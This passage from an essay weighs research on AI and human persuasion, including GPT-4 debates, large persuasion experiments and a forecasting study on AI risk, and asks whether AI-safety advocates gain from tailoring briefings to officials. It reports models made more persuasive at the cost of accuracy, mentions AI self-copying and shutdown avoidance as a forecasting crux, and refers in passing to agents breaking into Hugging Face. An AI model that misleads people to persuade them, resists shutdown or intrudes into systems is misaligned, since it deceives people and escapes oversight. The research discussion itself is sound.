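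They offer three explanations. The best reasons for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may also have misunderstood what particular groups believe. Or it may have known each group's average opinion and written stereotyped messages that put individuals off. Human advocates can make both mistakes too, for example by assuming that every Republican thinks like Josh Hawley.

Two further projects had similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports attitude changes of 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customised messages nor a conversation with the AI had a clear advantage over a single generic message. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) first asked British adults to choose repeatedly between two climate messages, each a random mixture of an opening, a claimed benefit and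 several policies. They then combined the most popular parts into one message for everyone, which was positive, stressed energy security and relied on tax incentives and investment. It raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%.

Sorace and colleagues also used the choices to predict the best mixture for each person. These individual messages worked better than the general one only among people who already favoured climate action. When the researchers deliberately showed people messages they were likely to dislike, support fell by more than well-matched messages had raised it. An advocate who misjudges which arguments an official will like may therefore lose more support than a good match would have gained.

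*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is more favourable to tailoring. In four studies, people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the style matched their personality. The effects were "rather small", and the researchers measured what people thought of the advertisements, not whether they changed their minds. They estimate that matching would move about 2,490 more of every 100,000 viewers past the midpoint of the rating scale. That could decide a close election, but the same rate would move two or three of the 100 people whom Ségerie thinks set the direction of AI policy.

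### Debates and conversations

A briefing is a conversation, so experiments with live exchanges might seem more relevant than those with fixed messages. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper by Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 820 participants debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than after a debate with a human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of people moved after debating a human, about 55% would move after debating GPT-4 with the information.

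Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.31). This does not prove that the information made the difference, though it is often read that way, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them is within the range of chance. Testing the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the information directly against GPT-4 without it. The published odds are consistent with either a large or a small benefit from the information.

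Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The successful methods worked by getting the model to present more information, but they also made its claims less accurate.

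In June 2026, some of the same researchers published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which compared AI systems with skilled humans, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers asked the human persuaders how they had argued. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. However, the study did not assign anyone to tailor or not to tailor their arguments.

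The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who turned to values may have faced more stubborn partners. Still, the result counts against the idea that finding a person's values is the key to persuading them. The best predictor of success was the number of factual claims in a conversation. AI systems made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the best-prepared debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

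Almost all of the effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The humans' average effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Why the results differ

Perfect tailoring should never do worse than sending everyone the same message, because someone who can tailor can always choose to send the general one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, makes this point and suggests asking which sort of personalisation helps, and by how much. When tailored messages do worse than general ones, the person or system choosing them must have guessed badly.

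How accurate the guesses must be depends on how much people differ. Suppose a general message raises support by 6 points. A message that matches the listener raises it by 8 and a mismatched one by 3. If the advocate picks the right message with probability q, tailoring raises support on average by

8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q

The expected gain from tailoring exceeds the general message's 6 points only when q, the advocate's chance of choosing the matching message, is above 0.6, so an advocate who is right half the time would do better with the general message. If matched messages raised support by only 6.5 points, because people respond to much the same things, she would have to choose correctly about 86% of the time for tailoring to do better.

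Tappin and colleagues could guess well because they had thousands of earlier reactions to learn from. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4 had only a few facts about each person, and its general message was already strong. Sorace and colleagues also had good data, but they had used it to build an excellent general message too, which left little room for tailoring to improve on it. The gains from tailoring also depend on the type of policy, since Tappin and colleagues found very different gains on two policies with the same method.

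In the debates in the working paper by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could respond to what its opponent said, which may matter more than having a profile of the opponent. In another experiment, GPT-4 asked people about a conspiracy theory they believed and answered their own reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect lasted at least two months. That figure doesn't show how much a standard rebuttal would have achieved, but answering a stated objection doesn't require guessing what the person thinks. García Martínez also answered a stated objection when a parliamentarian told her that company boards would stop dangerous systems.

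### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

None of these experiments was about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a much longer discussion of it in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were specialists suggested by the study's funder and the effective altruism community.

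In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on an eight-week project in which sceptics and people worried about AI risk read background material, wrote to one another and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both sides looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts most.

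The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% by the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments were not the reason they had changed their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of large animals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. These differences resemble the deep core beliefs that Sabatier and Weible say hardly ever change.

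One reader of the results suggested that people who predict something unprecedented need a longer argument than people who can point to history. Another thought this was probably true, but added that an argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails to move people chosen for their good record of prediction. Both may be right, but neither point would help an advocate reword the case to persuade a sceptical minister.

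The cruxes are more useful to an advocate. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about whether researchers could make AI systems do what people intend, while those that mattered to the sceptics were about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. An advocate who keeps presenting the evidence that convinced her may therefore fail to address the official's questions. Even a good answer might not achieve much, though. One of the best cruxes, whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, was likely to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

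The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. An official with the sceptics' views might support a permanent testing institute but reject an emergency ban.

The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. It ended three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so sceptics who asked for demonstrations may think differently now.

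People who have thought less about AI risk seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after a talk about AI and a conversation between two speakers. The median estimate of existential risk, if developers continue unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. Everyone heard the same message, there was no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk and begin at 50% are not typical. But together with the forecasters' reluctance to change their minds, the result suggests that whether an official already has a settled view matters more than whether the message is tailored.

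### From survey respondents to officials

Applying these results to a minister requires several inferences, which don't all favor the same conclusion. The experiments on the public varied only the argument, not the messenger or the policy request. Scott Wiener got Gavin Newsom's signature largely by changing what he asked for, which no online experiment about wording could have predicted. So the weak results for tailored arguments provide little evidence about whether to send a retired general or to ask for incident reports instead of a moratorium.

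An official's staff may read an advocate's memo first and pass on only two sentences of it. Those sentences can leave out whatever the advocate tailored to the official's values, which favours a message that an aide can repeat. Staff can also check facts. Participants in the 2026 experiments could not tell true claims from false ones, but if an advocate tried to overwhelm a select committee's researchers with 37 claims, the researchers would soon find the false ones.

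Unlike most survey respondents, an official may be constrained by a manifesto, a party whip and a record of earlier speeches. A message that shifts her private opinion by five points on a scale might therefore not change what she does. These constraints would weaken general messages too, so the advantage of tailoring could shrink. It could also grow if the advocate uses knowledge of the official to find an action that her commitments allow.

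The experiments may understate how much tailoring helps an advocate who meets an official repeatedly. GPT-4 was given a person's age and party, whereas an advocate may know after five meetings which objection remains and who else has been advising the official. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that all their persuaders were strangers, and that AI's advantage might not hold against someone the listener already trusts. The effect fades within months, which is another reason to meet again. But over several meetings, the official will notice if the advocate's reasons keep changing.

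Being caught tailoring a message would harm an advocate more than an advertiser. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that advertisements matched to personality still worked better when a pop-up had warned viewers about them. Those viewers could only ignore the next advertisement, whereas a minister who feels manipulated can refuse the next meeting and tell colleagues why.

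Officials also have reasons to hide their views that respondents in an anonymous survey do not. Helen Marsh, for example, might gain her leaders' approval by pretending to be sceptical. If a third of officials conceal what they think, an advocate who interprets every public record perfectly will still be right only about two times in three, barely above the 60% that the advocate in the earlier example had to exceed to justify the effort. This is a good reason to ask questions before choosing a case.

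### A trial of tailored briefings

An experiment on officials would avoid these difficulties. Suppose a campaign gives half of the lawmakers it meets a standard briefing and the other half a tailored one, then asks them all to sign a statement. Suppose also that 48% sign after the standard briefing, close to ControlAI's conversion rate, and 58% sign after the tailored one. Tailoring would then add ten signatures per hundred meetings, which would be a worthwhile gain.

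A trial needs enough lawmakers to tell that difference from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one, which they call 80% power. The first condition contributes 1.96 to the formula and the second 0.84. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ (0.58 − 0.48)²

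n = 7.84 × 0.4932 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 387

A slightly more exact formula gives 390 lawmakers per group, or 780 altogether. If all 650 members of the House of Commons agreed to a briefing, the trial would have a 73% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. ControlAI had held about 160 meetings by May 2026. A trial of that size, with 80 lawmakers in each group, would miss the difference about three times in four. It would be reliable only if about 70% of the lawmakers given the tailored briefing signed. If tailoring added five points instead of ten, each group would need about 1,560 people.

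A campaign could collect more data from the lawmakers who do agree to meet by making five separate requests of each, such as to ask a written question or join a debate. It would choose at random whether to support each request with a general or a tailored argument. With 160 lawmakers, this would give 800 results. They would not be fully independent, because an argument for one request might affect the answer to another, but comparing each lawmaker's responses to the two kinds of argument would remove much of the variation between lawmakers.

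Measuring concern on a scale before and after the meeting would also help. A difference of ten percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50% is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If people's answers before and after the meeting had a correlation of 0.8, the trial could detect a difference of that size with about 140 people in each group. However, officials may give polite or guarded answers, and a change in their answers doesn't mean they would sign.

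Experiments could also draw on larger groups. If one in ten of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators accepted a briefing, as in Britain, there would be nearly enough participants. MPs' staff are another option. Each MP has three to five, which makes at least 1,950 in total, and García Martínez already tries out new arguments on staffers. They don't sign statements, but they often decide what their employers read.

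A campaign that only has to choose between two styles of briefing may not need the usual standard of proof. With 80 lawmakers in each group and a true advantage of ten percentage points, the tailored briefing would get more signatures about nine times in ten, even though the difference would usually not be statistically significant. Preparation time also matters. A rise from 48% to 58% means about 21% more signatures from the same number of meetings. If tailoring adds more than 21% to the time each briefing takes, and plenty of lawmakers are still willing to meet, the general briefing will produce more signatures per hour of work. If only a few officials matter and each will meet once, the extra preparation time is a minor concern.
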